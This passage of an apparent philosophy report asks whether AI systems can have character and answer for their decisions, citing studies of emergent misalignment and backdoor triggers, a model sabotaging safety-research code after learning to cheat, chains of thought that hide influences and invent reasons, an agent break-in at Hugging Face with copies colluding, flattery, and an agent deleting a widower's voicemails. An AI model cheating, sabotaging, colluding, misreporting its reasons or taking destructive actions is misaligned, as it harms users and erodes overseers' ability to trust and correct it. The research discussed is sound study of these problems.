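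Attributability in Shoemaker's sense does not seem to require that the agent could have done otherwise. A father who runs into a burning house to fetch his daughter may say afterwards that he couldn't have done anything else. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt called this kind of constraint "volitional necessity", and people admire the father no less for it, because his love for his daughter made it impossible for him to stay outside. Porter and colleagues use a stricter notion of attributability, which is closer to Shoemaker's answerability. They think that if an act is attributable to an agent, it is reasonable to ask the agent for its reasons.

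The question is whether anything plays the role in an AI system that love plays in the father. Cares, in Shoemaker's sense, are emotional dispositions, and nobody can yet show that a language model has emotions. Commitments, or stands on what is worthwhile, may be easier to look for. An agent with commitments should have stable preferences that affect what it does.

### Do language models have stable values?

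Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes drawn from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They wanted to know whether a single scale of value could account for all of a model's choices. To allow for inconsistency, they gave each outcome an average value μ and a variance σ², and assumed that a model prefers outcome x to outcome y with probability

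Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If two outcomes have the same average, the model picks each half the time. If the averages are far apart and the variances small, it almost always picks the better one. The researchers estimated the averages and variances from some of the choices and checked how well they predicted the rest.

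The scale predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. A model's preferences are circular if it prefers a parrot to a bicycle, a bicycle to a piano, and a piano to a parrot. In the largest models, fewer than 1 percent of the sampled sets of three options were circular. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models' answers matched their highest-ranked outcome more than 60 percent of the time. Some of the values were disturbing. OpenAI's GPT-4o implicitly traded about ten American lives for one Japanese life, though it might deny this preference if asked directly. Larger models were also more averse to futures in which their preferences had been reversed.

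Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems "have already emerged" in AI, but a coherent ranking is weaker evidence of commitment than this suggests. An insurer's table of payments for lost limbs is coherent without reflecting any commitment. The models' rankings also grew more alike as the models grew larger. The researchers think this is probably because the models learned from much the same text. This similarity need not count against a model, since people who grow up in one village often share values too, but it leaves open whether the models hold these values or have merely learned to predict what people tend to choose.

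Small changes to a question can also change the answers a lot. *Cash or Comfort?* (2025) describes a test of how much money six models would accept for putting up with an inconvenience, such as a loss of time. When the researchers asked in a language other than English, the amount nearly always rose, in some cases a hundredfold. It is hard to believe that a model values the same hour so differently depending on the language, if it values the hour at all.

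In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 50, either with no writing task or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. The broad order of a model's preferences hardly changed across these settings, with an average correlation of 0.96. No setting made a model prefer nuclear war to a cure for Alzheimer's disease. But about 61 percent of outcomes moved significantly in rank between at least two settings, and the rate at which a model would trade one outcome for another typically varied by a factor of about 2.5. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing a death for six of seven regions of the world in the school essay, for two in the video script and for none in the other settings.

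In another test, Trhlik and colleagues had models rank countries. For one model, rewording the question made a significant difference in 10 percent of comparisons, while changing the task did so in 37 percent. They infer that a model has a separate stance for each setting rather than a single set of values.

People are not very consistent either. In 1973 John Darley and Daniel Batson sent 40 theology students past a man slumped in a doorway. Of those with time to spare, 63 percent offered help, compared with 10 percent of those in a hurry. Some philosophers have concluded from such experiments that character matters less than people think, but few say the students had no character. A pupil may also write a school essay defending a view she would never act on. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate changes in a model's preferences from changes in its prediction of what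 the user expected. If the models were only predicting what a school essay should contain, the essays show very little about their values.

Conduct is therefore better evidence than stated choices, but the evidence from conduct is mixed. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) cites work in which models' preferences matched the advice they gave about donations and the requests they refused, but had mixed effects, or none, on how well the models performed tasks. People usually work harder when something they care about is at stake. A model that ranks saving lives very highly, yet does no better on a task when lives depend on it, lacks one of the ordinary signs of caring. But the model might already have been doing its best, in which case higher stakes would make no difference, as with a person who always works as hard as she can.

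### What happens when training changes one habit?

A model's values might still be a loose collection of habits, each picked up from a different part of its training. Studies of what researchers call emergent misalignment are evidence against this. In February 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues described training GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples in which it answered a coding request with code that contained a security flaw and didn't tell the user. They then asked the model about things unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, or what a user who was fed up with her husband should do.

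On eight questions the researchers had selected, the retrained model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 percent of the time, and the original model never did. The retrained model praised Nazi leaders, said AI should enslave humanity, and suggested having a user's husband killed. On a broader set of questions chosen in advance, its rate was about 6 percent. The version of the study published in *Nature* in January 2026 reported rates as high as 50 percent.

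The researchers also trained another copy of the model on the same flawed code, but this time the users in the examples said they needed it for a security class. That copy's answers to the other questions stayed normal, so learning to write flawed code did not by itself change the model's conduct. The change seems to have depended on what the code implied about the character of whoever was writing it, since a helpful teacher might write flawed code for a class, but only a malicious or careless programmer would give it to a customer without warning.

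Later in 2025, Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found a pattern of activity in such models that was strongest when they processed the words of morally dubious characters. Strengthening this pattern made a normal model misbehave, and weakening it made a misaligned one behave better. A few hundred examples of good conduct were enough to undo most of the damage.

These results look like the care-commitment clusters that Shoemaker identifies with character traits. If a man starts cheating his customers and soon afterwards becomes vicious at home, his friends will suspect a single cause. But they would not expect a few hundred good examples to put him right. Human character changes slowly because it rests on years of attachments and habits, whereas a model's seems to rest on something an engineer can turn up or down. It is still a character while it lasts. A brain injury can change a man's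 character overnight, and the people who live with him still have to deal with his new character.

The models also often behaved as they had before retraining. Even on the selected questions, the retrained GPT-4o gave acceptable answers about four times in five. Betley and colleagues trained other copies to write flawed code only when a particular marker appeared in the request, and these gave hostile answers when the marker was present and almost never when it was absent. A man who recommends murder to one in five of the unhappy wives who ask his advice is plainly dangerous, and nobody would call his other answers his true character. It is harder to judge the character of a system whose hostility depends on a marker in the request.

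### Which agent would have the character?

One explanation is that the model contains something like a cast of characters, and that the marker changes which of them is speaking. Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds proposed in 2023 that we should think of a language model as playing roles, and they illustrated this with the game of twenty questions. A user asks a model to think of an object, then asks it questions until it reveals the object. If the user regenerates the last reply, the model may name a different object that also fits all its earlier answers. This is because it never settled on an object, but was producing what a player with one in mind might say.

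An act attributed to "the AI" could belong to one of three things. The trained model is the network itself, which stays the same while thousands of people use it. A running copy handles one conversation or task and usually keeps nothing afterwards. The character is the persona that users meet, such as a polite assistant with a name. The same network can present a different character if a user asks for a villain, and a company can put a new network behind an old name. In April 2025 OpenAI updated the version of GPT-4o that ran in ChatGPT, and users found that the assistant had begun to flatter them. The company withdrew the update within days. One could describe this as a lapse by the same character or as a different character temporarily appearing under the same name.

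Children, animals and psychopaths raise no such difficulty. When Nell plays a pirate and really kicks her brother, everyone knows to speak to Nell, not the pirate. Colin acts charming to his neighbour, but the greedy man behind the act has one body and one life, and goes on the cruise himself.

Each candidate for the bearer of an AI system's character faces an objection. If a running copy lies to a user, the lie seems to be evidence about every other copy, since they all share the same network. This does not hold even for identical twins, whose characters may differ a good deal. Yet a copy may also say strange things because of a long and peculiar conversation, and then its conduct is little evidence about copies that never had that conversation. The persona is what people admire or dislike, but it may be only a role. The trained model has the lasting dispositions, but those include the ability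 to play saints and murderers on request.

The trained model seems the best candidate for attributability, because a character has to explain conduct across many occasions and only the model lasts that long. We learn little about an actor from the roles he plays, but we might learn something from the parts he turns down. Similarly, what a model refuses to do in every role and setting would be better evidence of a commitment than anything it says in one of them. This standard is hard to meet, since many models that refuse a harmful request when it is made directly have complied when the user presented it as fiction.

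### The Hugging Face agents

If the agents that broke into Hugging Face were copies of one model, chance and the messages each had read probably determined which ones joined the attack (some 700) and which did not (about 500). The split would not show that the 500 were more honest. Any character that the break-in showed would belong to the model, which was apparently ready to cheat and to help other copies of itself.

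OpenAI's finding that an earlier training run had reinforced cheating fits this. In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks also began to misbehave in other ways. Asked to work on code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the code 12 percent of the time. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it kept cheating, but most of the other misconduct disappeared. So a model's readiness to cheat can be part of something broader or an isolated habit, depending on how the model learned it.

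The break-in cannot show which of these it was. To find out, researchers would have to test whether the same model deceived users when no test score was at stake, and whether it helped other agents when doing so conflicted with its own task. If it did neither, the attack would be more like Ruth's whim than Colin's fraud.

### Could there be a character without feeling?

Suppose a future model passed all these tests but felt nothing. It would keep the same priorities in every language and role, try harder when they were at stake, and refuse whatever conflicted with them. It would have no cares in Shoemaker's sense, but it might still have commitments, and on his theory either is enough for attributability.

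Companies offer a partial precedent. Courtenage cites the philosopher Kendy Hess, who argues that a company's structure can embody "a logically coherent set of commitments about fact and value". People call some companies ruthless, and may still do so after all the staff have changed, even if every employee is kind. Courtenage thinks that companies, unlike machines, can be responsible because their choices depend on their human members. One could likewise say that a company's commitments are real only because its members find some things worthwhile. A model has no such members, so anyone defending the claim that it has a character would have to say that taking a stand on what is worthwhile is a matter of how an agent reasons and acts, whatever it feels.

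If the defender is right, the model would have a rather thin character. It could be honest or deceitful, fair or biased, and people could fittingly think better or worse of it for that, but many other words of praise would not apply. A nurse who answers a confused man's question for the tenth time is admirably patient because she is tired and resists the urge to snap at him. A chatbot will answer the question a hundred times in the same friendly tone, but if it is never irritated, it is not showing that kind of patience.

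## Can an AI system answer for its decisions?

A chatbot will explain itself as often as anyone asks. Suppose a housing charity has one empty flat and lets an AI system choose between Maria's family and another. The system picks the other family, and Maria asks why. An older kind of program might report that her application scored 61 points and the other family's scored 68, and list the entries on her form that lowered her score. A system built on a language model might reply that the other family's daughter has asthma and lives in a damp basement. Maria can argue with that reason by pointing out that her son has asthma too.

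### Explanations and justifications

The list of entries is an explanation of what produced Maria's result, and the remark about the daughter is a justification, a reason for thinking the result was right. Tollon uses this distinction, which he takes from Clément Henin and Daniel Le Métayer, to argue that AI systems are exempt from answerability. An explanation only describes what went on in the system, whereas people assess a justification by standards outside the system, such as the law. Tollon holds that AI systems can offer only technical explanations. He infers that they make no judgments, so it makes no sense to ask whether their judgments are good. If a doctor recommends an operation after consulting a diagnostic program, the judgment is the doctor's.

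Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, makes a similar distinction by comparing an answerable person with an eyewitness. The eyewitness can report exactly what happened, but the answerable person has to say what good he saw in his own action.

Tollon's paper appeared in May 2022, six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Chatbots now argue for their choices in plain language, so AI systems no longer offer only technical explanations. But his conclusion might still be true. A minister's spokesman can defend a decision he had no part in, perhaps better than the minister could, so a fluent defence doesn't show that the speaker made any judgment. And a woman who loses her speech after a stroke may still be shrewd about whom to trust. What a system can say is therefore a poor test of whether it judges. It is more useful to ask whether the considerations in its answer are the ones that led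 to its decision.

Sceptics doubt that AI systems can answer for their decisions. *Black Box Deployed* (2025) warns that language models often construct their explanations after the decision, and that people who mistake these for moral reasoning will credit the models with an understanding they lack. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) concludes that people can judge a model's outputs by moral standards even though the model is not a proper subject of responsibility. People can likewise call a standard rejection letter heartless without expecting the letter to answer for it. Whether a language model differs from the letter depends partly on how its explanations are related to its decisions.

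### Who owes Maria an answer?

Coeckelbergh (2019) argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability* that agents are responsible for their decisions and also to the people those decisions affect, who may demand reasons. He assumes that only humans can really give reasons, so the people who develop and use an AI system owe an explanation to the people it affects. A judge who lengthens a prison sentence on a program's advice, and cannot say why the program gave it, acts in ignorance and also fails the prisoner. Coeckelbergh does not ask for a complete account of the causes, because people who explain themselves normally select what the listener needs to know.

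Kiener argues that a person can owe an answer without being at fault. In Bernard Williams's example, a lorry driver runs over a child through sheer bad luck. Kiener thinks the driver must answer to the parents, even if he can say only that he did his best, because drivers have an obligation to guard against such accidents. Shoemaker denies that the driver is answerable, because the accident does not reflect any judgment the driver made. If Kiener is right, the charity's director may have to answer for a harmful choice by the system even though she tested it carefully. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) also requires the human in charge to answer first, and holds her open to blame only if she can neither justify nor excuse what happened.

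Tigard (2021), in *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem*, wants people to be able to get answers from the system itself. He worries that people lose touch with the world when machines do things to them for reasons they cannot discover. He proposes "technological answerability", the capacity of a system to recognise people's demands for answers and respond to them. If an elderly woman asks her care robot why the lights have dimmed, it might tell her that she sleeps better when night-time begins at seven. She does not need to know how its circuits work. Tigard does not claim that the robot would have reasons as a person does, and he thinks that full answerability depends on distinctly human capacities.

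Today's chatbots have much of the capacity he described, but another of his examples shows why this may not be enough. A listener asks a music app why it recommended an unfamiliar band. The app might reply that she has enjoyed similar music, or that the record company paid for the recommendation. If the company paid and the app mentions only her taste, she will accept a misleading answer. Tigard and Tollon both worry about this kind of deception. A human go-between would not solve the problem, because a director who can only repeat the system's own explanation is as likely as the system to mislead Maria.

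### Are the stated reasons the real ones?

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what actually influenced the decision. They usually cannot see this directly, so they change one thing in the question and check whether the decision changes. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) gives the example of a model judging whether Jordan, who stayed late at work, was being generous or trying to take credit. If the model says "generous" but changes its verdict when researchers add the word "secretly", a faithful explanation should mention the secrecy.

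*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) tested whether models acknowledge what influenced their answers. The test added hints such as "A Stanford Professor thinks the answer is D" to multiple-choice questions, and some models switched to the suggested answer. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained to write out a long chain of thought before it answers, described the hint's influence in 59 percent of such cases. A DeepSeek model without this training did so in 7 percent.

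*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the method to 12 reasoning models, with 498 questions and six kinds of hint. When a hint had changed the answer, the models' chains of thought acknowledged it between 39.7 and 89.9 percent of the time, depending on the model. A keyword search found such acknowledgments in about 87.5 percent of the chains of thought but only 28.6 percent of the final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the influence and suppress it, though they may sometimes have left it out to be brief. Young also notes that different ways of classifying the same cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. The gap between the chains of thought and the final answers still matters to Maria, because she would normally see only the final answer.

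A model might also conceal a reason when asked for it directly. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked three models for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century. Albert Einstein appeared in over 99 percent of the lists. The researchers then inserted a reason for leaving him out into the model's chain of thought, as if the model had written it. The reason was either respectable, such as that pseudoscientists had exploited his name, or an outburst about hating humans. Across 50 requests of this kind, the expected item appeared in only 7 to 44 percent of lists, depending on the model and the sort of reason.

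Hao and colleagues next asked the models why they had left the item out. The models disclosed the respectable reasons in 14, 35 and 71 percent of cases, and the hateful ones in 1, 5 and 18 percent. Otherwise they tended to invent a reason, for example that Einstein overshadowed other scientists who deserved a mention. Because a researcher had planted the reasons, one could argue that they were not the models' own. That would explain a general reluctance to mention them, but not why the models disclosed the respectable ones so much more often. Some replies show that the models had access to the planted reason. One described an irrational instruction in its "private" thinking and called it a critical error.

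The experiment is also a reason to take a chain of thought seriously, because changing it changed what the models did. This matters for the break-in at Hugging Face, where the conclusion that the agents knew the attack was wrong relies on their written reasoning as well as their conduct. That reasoning is probably better evidence than anything the agents might have said afterwards, though it may omit some of what influenced them.

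### Does the answer help predict the next decision?

These experiments look for particular omissions, and an explanation might be useful in spite of them. If the housing system really chose the other family because of the damp, Maria should be able to guess what it would have done if their flat had been dry. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had other AI models make such guesses about 18 models on 7,000 pairs of similar questions, including medical diagnoses and moral dilemmas. They made each guess with and without the model's explanation of its first answer. If the guesser is right with probability a₀ without the explanation and a₁ with it, the explanation's value is

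(a₁ − a₀) / (1 − a₀),

which is the share of mistakes it removes. If accuracy rises from 70 to 79 percent, for instance, the value is 0.3. The explanations removed between 11 and 37 percent of mistakes. Explanations by the model itself also helped more than explanations by another model that had given the same answer, which suggests that a model knows something about itself that outsiders do not.

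But between 5 and 15 percent of the explanations misled all five guessers. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it drove straight on and four women if it swerved. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 let it drive on, explaining that its principle was not to intervene when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. It had spared the women both times, so the principle did not decide its choice. However, Mayne and colleagues found little sign that the models generally hid social prejudices. When the models predicted people's incomes, for example, changes to education and occupation produced more misleading explanations than changes to race or sex. They think the models mostly had trouble expressing how they used the facts that mattered most.

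Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tried something close to an appeal. He asked small models to choose between candidates, such as films, from short profiles and to say why they had rejected one. A typical reply was that the profile did not mention the director's death. Rastogi then added a sentence supplying the missing fact and asked again. In one group of three models, the missing fact led the models to choose the rejected candidate more often than an irrelevant sentence of similar length did. When only one of the two sentences had this effect, it was the missing fact about three and a half times as often as the irrelevant sentence. The effect did not clearly recur in three other models, or in the first three when they had six candidates instead of four.

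About 32 percent of the specific complaints were false, because the profile already contained the information the model listed as missing. It is as if the charity had rejected Maria for leaving out her income when she had filled it in. Larger models may make fewer of these errors, but an applicant has little chance of resolving a false complaint.

### Can a model observe its own states?

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that language models have no access to the processes that generate their outputs, so their accounts of themselves are unlikely to come from introspection. It adds that asking a model for an explanation may change its decision, and that existing faithfulness tests do not suit this kind of explanation. Some experiments suggest that the claim of no access is too strong.

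In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested whether Anthropic's Claude models could notice changes made to their internal activity. He recorded how a model's activity differed when it read text in capital letters, added that pattern while the model was doing something else, and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1 reported something to do with loudness or shouting before it had written anything that could have given the answer away. The best models did this about 20 percent of the time when the pattern was added at the right strength and in the right part of the network. Lindsey writes that "failures of introspection remain the norm".

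Another of his experiments comes closer to answerability. The researchers made it appear that the model had said "bread" where the word made no sense. When asked about it, the model said the word was an accident. If they had also planted the concept of bread in its earlier activity, the model said it had meant the word. So it seems to have used its own earlier states, and not only the transcript, to judge whether the word was intended. This also means the model could be led to claim a choice it had not made.

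What models report may depend heavily on what they have been led to expect. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found that a version of the model Qwen almost never reported injected concepts. After it read a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, its detection rate rose from 0.3 to 39.9 percent, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percent. Detection also varies by concept. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), the rate was at least 32 percent for 242 of the 500 concepts tested and lower for the rest. But even a model that noticed every injected concept might not know why it had turned Maria down, just as a man can know he is thinking about his mother without realizing that this is why he was short with his wife.

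### People invent reasons too

*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) points out that people have no access to the workings of their brains either. When asked to explain a choice, both people and language models give reasons that make sense of it. People's reasons can be very wrong. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported asking shoppers to choose the best of four pairs of stockings, which were in fact identical. Shoppers preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. None mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it could have affected their choice.

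In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. Sometimes they used a conjuring trick to hand people the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps. The rest of the time they explained a choice they hadn't made. One man praised a woman's earrings, though the woman he had picked wore none.

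Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux studied a patient whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the halves of his brain. They showed a snowy scene to the half that cannot speak and a chicken's claw to the half that can. His left hand, which the silent half controlled, picked out a picture of a shovel. He explained that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

If inventing a reason were enough to exempt an agent, few people would be answerable for anything. But the experiments deliberately remove the connection between reasons and choices. The stockings were identical, so quality could not have determined the choice. If one pair had had a hole in it, most shoppers would have left it on the table and given the right reason. The experiments with hints are artificial in a similar way, so Mayne and colleagues' ordinary pairs of questions make a fairer comparison. Nobody seems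 to have run their test on people with the same questions, so we cannot say whether human explanations would remove more or less than a third of an observer's mistakes.

People also tend to stick to the reasons they give. In a later version of the photograph experiment, participants came to prefer the faces they had mistakenly defended. If the charity's director tells Maria that damp homes come first, the director will find it awkward to ignore damp next month, and Maria can remind her of what she said. A new copy of the system usually remembers nothing, so its earlier answer does not constrain its later decisions unless someone supplies a record.

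### How unreliable can the answers be?

No percentage marks the point at which answerability fails, because a false explanation can hide either a judgment or the lack of one. The shoppers' explanations hid the lack of a judgment, since a stocking is no better for being on the right. The same is true when a model changes its mind about a dilemma because someone has relabelled the options. But if GPT-5.2 spared the women because it gave their lives more weight, it acted on a judgment that people could fairly ask it to defend, and its explanation about not taking active measures was a bad answer. Similarly, Hubbs's man with a racial prejudice is still the right person to ask for a justification, even if he tells everyone that he is worried about noise.

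An agent is not answerable for a decision that wasn't based on anything the agent treated as a reason. If most of its decisions are like this, the agent as a whole is exempt. The evidence counts against exempting language models completely, because their explanations would be unlikely to help predict their decisions if they bore no relation to the actual basis for those decisions. But predictive explanations are not enough to make a system answerable. A label on a thermostat that reads "heating comes on below 18 degrees" predicts exactly what the thermostat will do, yet the thermostat isn't answerable, because it cannot consider any reason for leaving the heating off.

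When Maria says that her son has asthma too, an answerable decision-maker would reconsider or give her what Shoemaker calls "instead of" reasons, explaining why the other family's need was still greater. A system that gave the flat to anyone who complained firmly enough would not be weighing her objection, and neither would one that kept its decision and produced a new reason each time she refuted the last. Chatbots' readiness to apologise suggests that some would behave in the first way. Researchers could test for both faults by giving some applicants a relevant new fact to raise and others an irrelevant one, and comparing the results.

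Part of this can already be measured. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) proposes scoring how well a model's moral arguments stand up to challenge, whichever moral theory they rely on. It scores the model's reasoning before the verdict separately from its justification afterwards, and treats a mismatch between the two as a sign of reduced accountability. The paper uses "accountability" to mean being able to justify a decision, which is closer to what this report calls answerability. Good scores on both would not show whether the arguments affected the decision, so the method needs to be used alongside experiments like Rastogi's.

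Language models may already be answerable for some decisions under Angela Smith's test, which is easier to meet than Shoemaker's. Existing models seem to be answerable under Shoemaker's test only in some areas, if at all, and more so where rewording a question does not change their decisions.

### A child's reasons, a psychopath's reasons and a model's

When Nell's father asks why she drew on his desk, she may say "I wanted to", which is a poor justification but probably true. A language model can give a good justification for a decision while misreporting what actually led to it. Juno, the guide dog, cannot give any reasons, so she does not mislead anyone about why she stopped.

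Colin is closer. He can discuss his decision to take the cruise as fluently as anyone, and the price and the weather really did influence him. His neighbour's home did not influence him, and nothing he says about it would show that it had. A language model's answers usually mention other people, and if asked about the same fraud, it would probably mention the neighbour first. But the experiments give us reason to doubt that the considerations it mentions are always the ones that influence its decisions.

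The evidence therefore most resembles what a psychopath tells a parole board. The patients Blair tested may have condemned every offence because they wanted to seem reformed, and language models' training also favours acceptable answers. Developers commonly train them with a reward model, a second model that scores their replies according to what people like. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* offers some evidence that this makes their explanations less faithful. The comparison applies only to how far we can trust the answers. Colin's conduct shows that his neighbour's interests don't matter to him, but no experiment has shown that language models in general are indifferent to others' interests.

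A parole board also has only one prisoner and one past to consider, but Maria's charity could rerun her application a thousand times, changing only her son's health or the colour of her front door, and see which changes altered the decision. It could then tell her what had counted against her, whether or not the system's own explanation was true.

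## Can an AI system be accountable to those it harms?

Maria wanted a reason that she could argue with, but a person hurt by an AI system may want something more. Suppose Arthur, a widower, lets an AI agent look after his phone. He has mentioned to it that he listens to his late wife's voicemails most evenings. One night the phone runs short of space, and the agent deletes the voicemails because they are old and take up a lot of room. When Arthur asks why the next morning, the agent gives that reason and says it is deeply sorry. He is still furious, because he wants it to understand what it has taken from him.

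If Arthur's nephew had done the same, Arthur's anger would be fitting. The nephew knew what the messages meant, and he either forgot or thought that some free space mattered more. On Shoemaker's account, anger at the agent fits only if the agent was also capable of regard, meaning it could take up Arthur's point of view and give it weight.

### Tollon's argument against anger at machines

Tollon describes bystanders who see a car hit somebody and look around angrily for the driver, then find that the car drives itself. He worries that their anger will have no fitting target, which may leave them dissatisfied even if philosophers can show that there is no gap in responsibility.

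Tollon denies that the car could be the target. He uses "regard" to mean the ability to weigh other people's interests. He thinks that existing AI systems lack this ability, and so cannot have poor regard for anyone, just as a stone cannot have poor eyesight. He adds that an offender must be able to appreciate the injured person's complaint. He holds that psychopaths cannot do this because they cannot take up that person's perspective, and that AI systems cannot take up any perspective.

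When Tollon published this in 2022, the AI systems most people encountered were ones that recommended films or ranked applicants. If Arthur had asked a present-day chatbot whether to delete the voicemails, it would very likely have advised him not to and mentioned his grief. This does not prove that the chatbot weighs anyone's interests, because the considerations a model mentions may not affect its output. But it is rash to say that no system can weigh them. Arthur's agent may even have failed in the same way his nephew would have, by not using an ability it had.

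The point about perspectives is harder to answer. Tollon says it is enough for his purposes that no AI system is conscious yet. That helps him only if an agent must be conscious to take up someone else's perspective, and he doesn't argue for this.

### Does regard need feeling?

Shoemaker developed his theory by studying human beings, and Tigard (2021) acknowledges in *Artificial Agents in Natural Moral Communities* that applying it to machines departs from Shoemaker's inquiry. Shoemaker leaves unclear whether accountability requires both cognitive and emotional empathy or only one of them. An AI system that feels nothing lacks emotional empathy, so it is exempt from accountability if both are required but might not be if either is enough.

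The philosopher Elisa Aaltola thinks the emotional part of empathy is what matters for moral agency. She points out that psychopaths are good at working out what others feel but bad at sharing it, whereas autistic people tend to be the reverse, and that people doubt the moral agency of psychopaths, not of autistic people. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, replies that psychopaths may simply be bad moral agents, who understand morality but don't follow it. If they are not moral agents at all, the cause may be one of their other impairments, such as the weak grip on their own long-term good that Paul Litton describes. Semler's reply seems right but limited. Psychopaths differ from other people in several ways at once, so they cannot show what an agent lacking only shared feeling would be like.

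Suppose it was Arthur's sister who wiped the messages, in too much of a hurry to check, and that she feels no pang when he tells her because she takes a medicine that dulls her emotions. But she sees at once what the messages meant to him, admits that she should have checked, and spends the weekend trying to recover them. Many people in Arthur's place would accept that she understood what she had done, and would stop being angry. So a person can apparently give the acknowledgment an angry person wants without feeling much at the time. However, the sister can draw on her own past grief and hurt when she thinks about Arthur, and an AI system may have no such past.

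### Could a moral agent feel nothing?

Philosophers of mind imagine zombies, creatures that behave exactly as people do but have no experiences. A zombie says "ouch" when it touches a hot stove but feels no pain. In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) argues that such a creature could not be a moral agent. It could give to charity or betray a friend, but it would not rejoice at saving a life or feel guilty about taking one. She argues that algorithms could not be moral agents either. She thinks they are already zombies of a limited kind, since they make some of the decisions that people make and feel nothing.

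According to Véliz, a moral agent's reasons are things that matter to it. Suppose a robot offers to carry a man's shopping because the bags are heavy. Véliz says the weight of the bags is only an instruction to the robot, because the robot has no desire to spare the man's arms and no idea what aching arms feel like. An unfeeling system's values can be no more than a list of items, perhaps with a number for the importance of each. Nothing matters to an agent without sentience, the capacity to feel pleasure and pain, so it cannot act for moral reasons or be accountable for ignoring them.

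Véliz illustrates this with the algorithms that some American for-profit colleges use to find recruits. The algorithms look for people in poor areas who have clicked on advertisements for payday loans, although the colleges' diplomas do little for them in the job market. Such an algorithm cannot consider whether its task is decent. Véliz also says that people can only program an algorithm, not persuade it with good reasons. These remarks are less true of language models, which may object to writing the advertisements and which users can sometimes talk out of a plan. Her main argument survives, because she can say that the model's objections do not come from caring about anything.

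Semler argues that moral agency requires access consciousness, which is the availability of information for memory and reasoning, but not phenomenal consciousness, which is what an experience is like from the inside. On her account, a moral agent must act intentionally, possess moral concepts, and understand and respond to moral reasons, and a robot without experiences could do all of this. A belief need not be an experience, since people can believe that Switzerland is a country without feeling anything about it. A desire need not be one either, as when a lecturer wants a pen for the whiteboard. If a robot believes that helping a stranger is right, and wants to do what is right, then it has a moral reason to help him and acts on it.

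The concept of pain is a harder case for Semler, because a robot that had never been hurt would lack the part of the concept that comes from being hurt. But the robot could know that people in pain want it to stop, how pain affects what they do, and that causing it is bad. She thinks this is enough for the robot to know its obligations. Similarly, nobody can imagine what suffering is like for an octopus, yet many people understand why it would be wrong to cause it.

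In 2006 Nicolas Danziger and colleagues reported tests on 12 patients born unable to feel physical pain. The patients' general knowledge of what hurts was normal, and they could recognise pain in other people's faces. But when they watched clips of injuries in which the victim made no sound and showed no reaction, they underestimated the pain. The results suggest that someone can know a good deal about pain without having felt it, though less reliably when the sufferer gives no sign. They do not settle the dispute, because the patients could still feel lonely, frightened or sad, and so knew what it is to suffer.

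Véliz holds that a moral agent need not have felt every kind of pain, as long as it has some sense of what pleasure and pain are. Semler doubts that so little experience is enough. Someone who has only been sad does not know what depression is like, and a depressed friend might resent her claiming to. If understanding must extend so far beyond a person's own experience, Semler sees no clear reason why it requires any experience at all. But someone who has drunk tea and never coffee still knows what it is for a drink to have a taste, which a person born without taste or smell does not. Véliz's view requires only a similar difference between agents that have some experience of pleasure and pain and those that have none.

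Semler imagines a zombie, an agent without consciousness, that has harmed someone, can explain why this was wrong, and offers to compensate the victim. She asks why it would need to have been hurt itself for us to hold it responsible, and thinks that those who insist on consciousness owe her an explanation. She admits that her argument is partly speculative, since no agent of this kind exists. She also accepts that it will not convince people who, like Strawson and Shoemaker, give emotions a central place in their theories of responsibility.

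The zombie can give and weigh moral reasons, so it would probably be answerable in Shoemaker's sense. To be accountable to Arthur, it would also have to appreciate his loss, and it could not do this if appreciating a loss includes feeling something about it. Altehenger and her co-authors argue that some AI systems can be blameworthy, but they claim this only for responsibility as attributability. They argue that these systems' behaviour can show the quality of their will, which they explain through Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder's theory of desire.

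### Tigard's proposal

In 1979 a robot arm at a Ford plant in Michigan struck and killed a worker called Robert Williams. Four years later a jury awarded his family $10 million against the robot's manufacturer. Tigard cites the case and asks whether people might also hold more advanced machines responsible.

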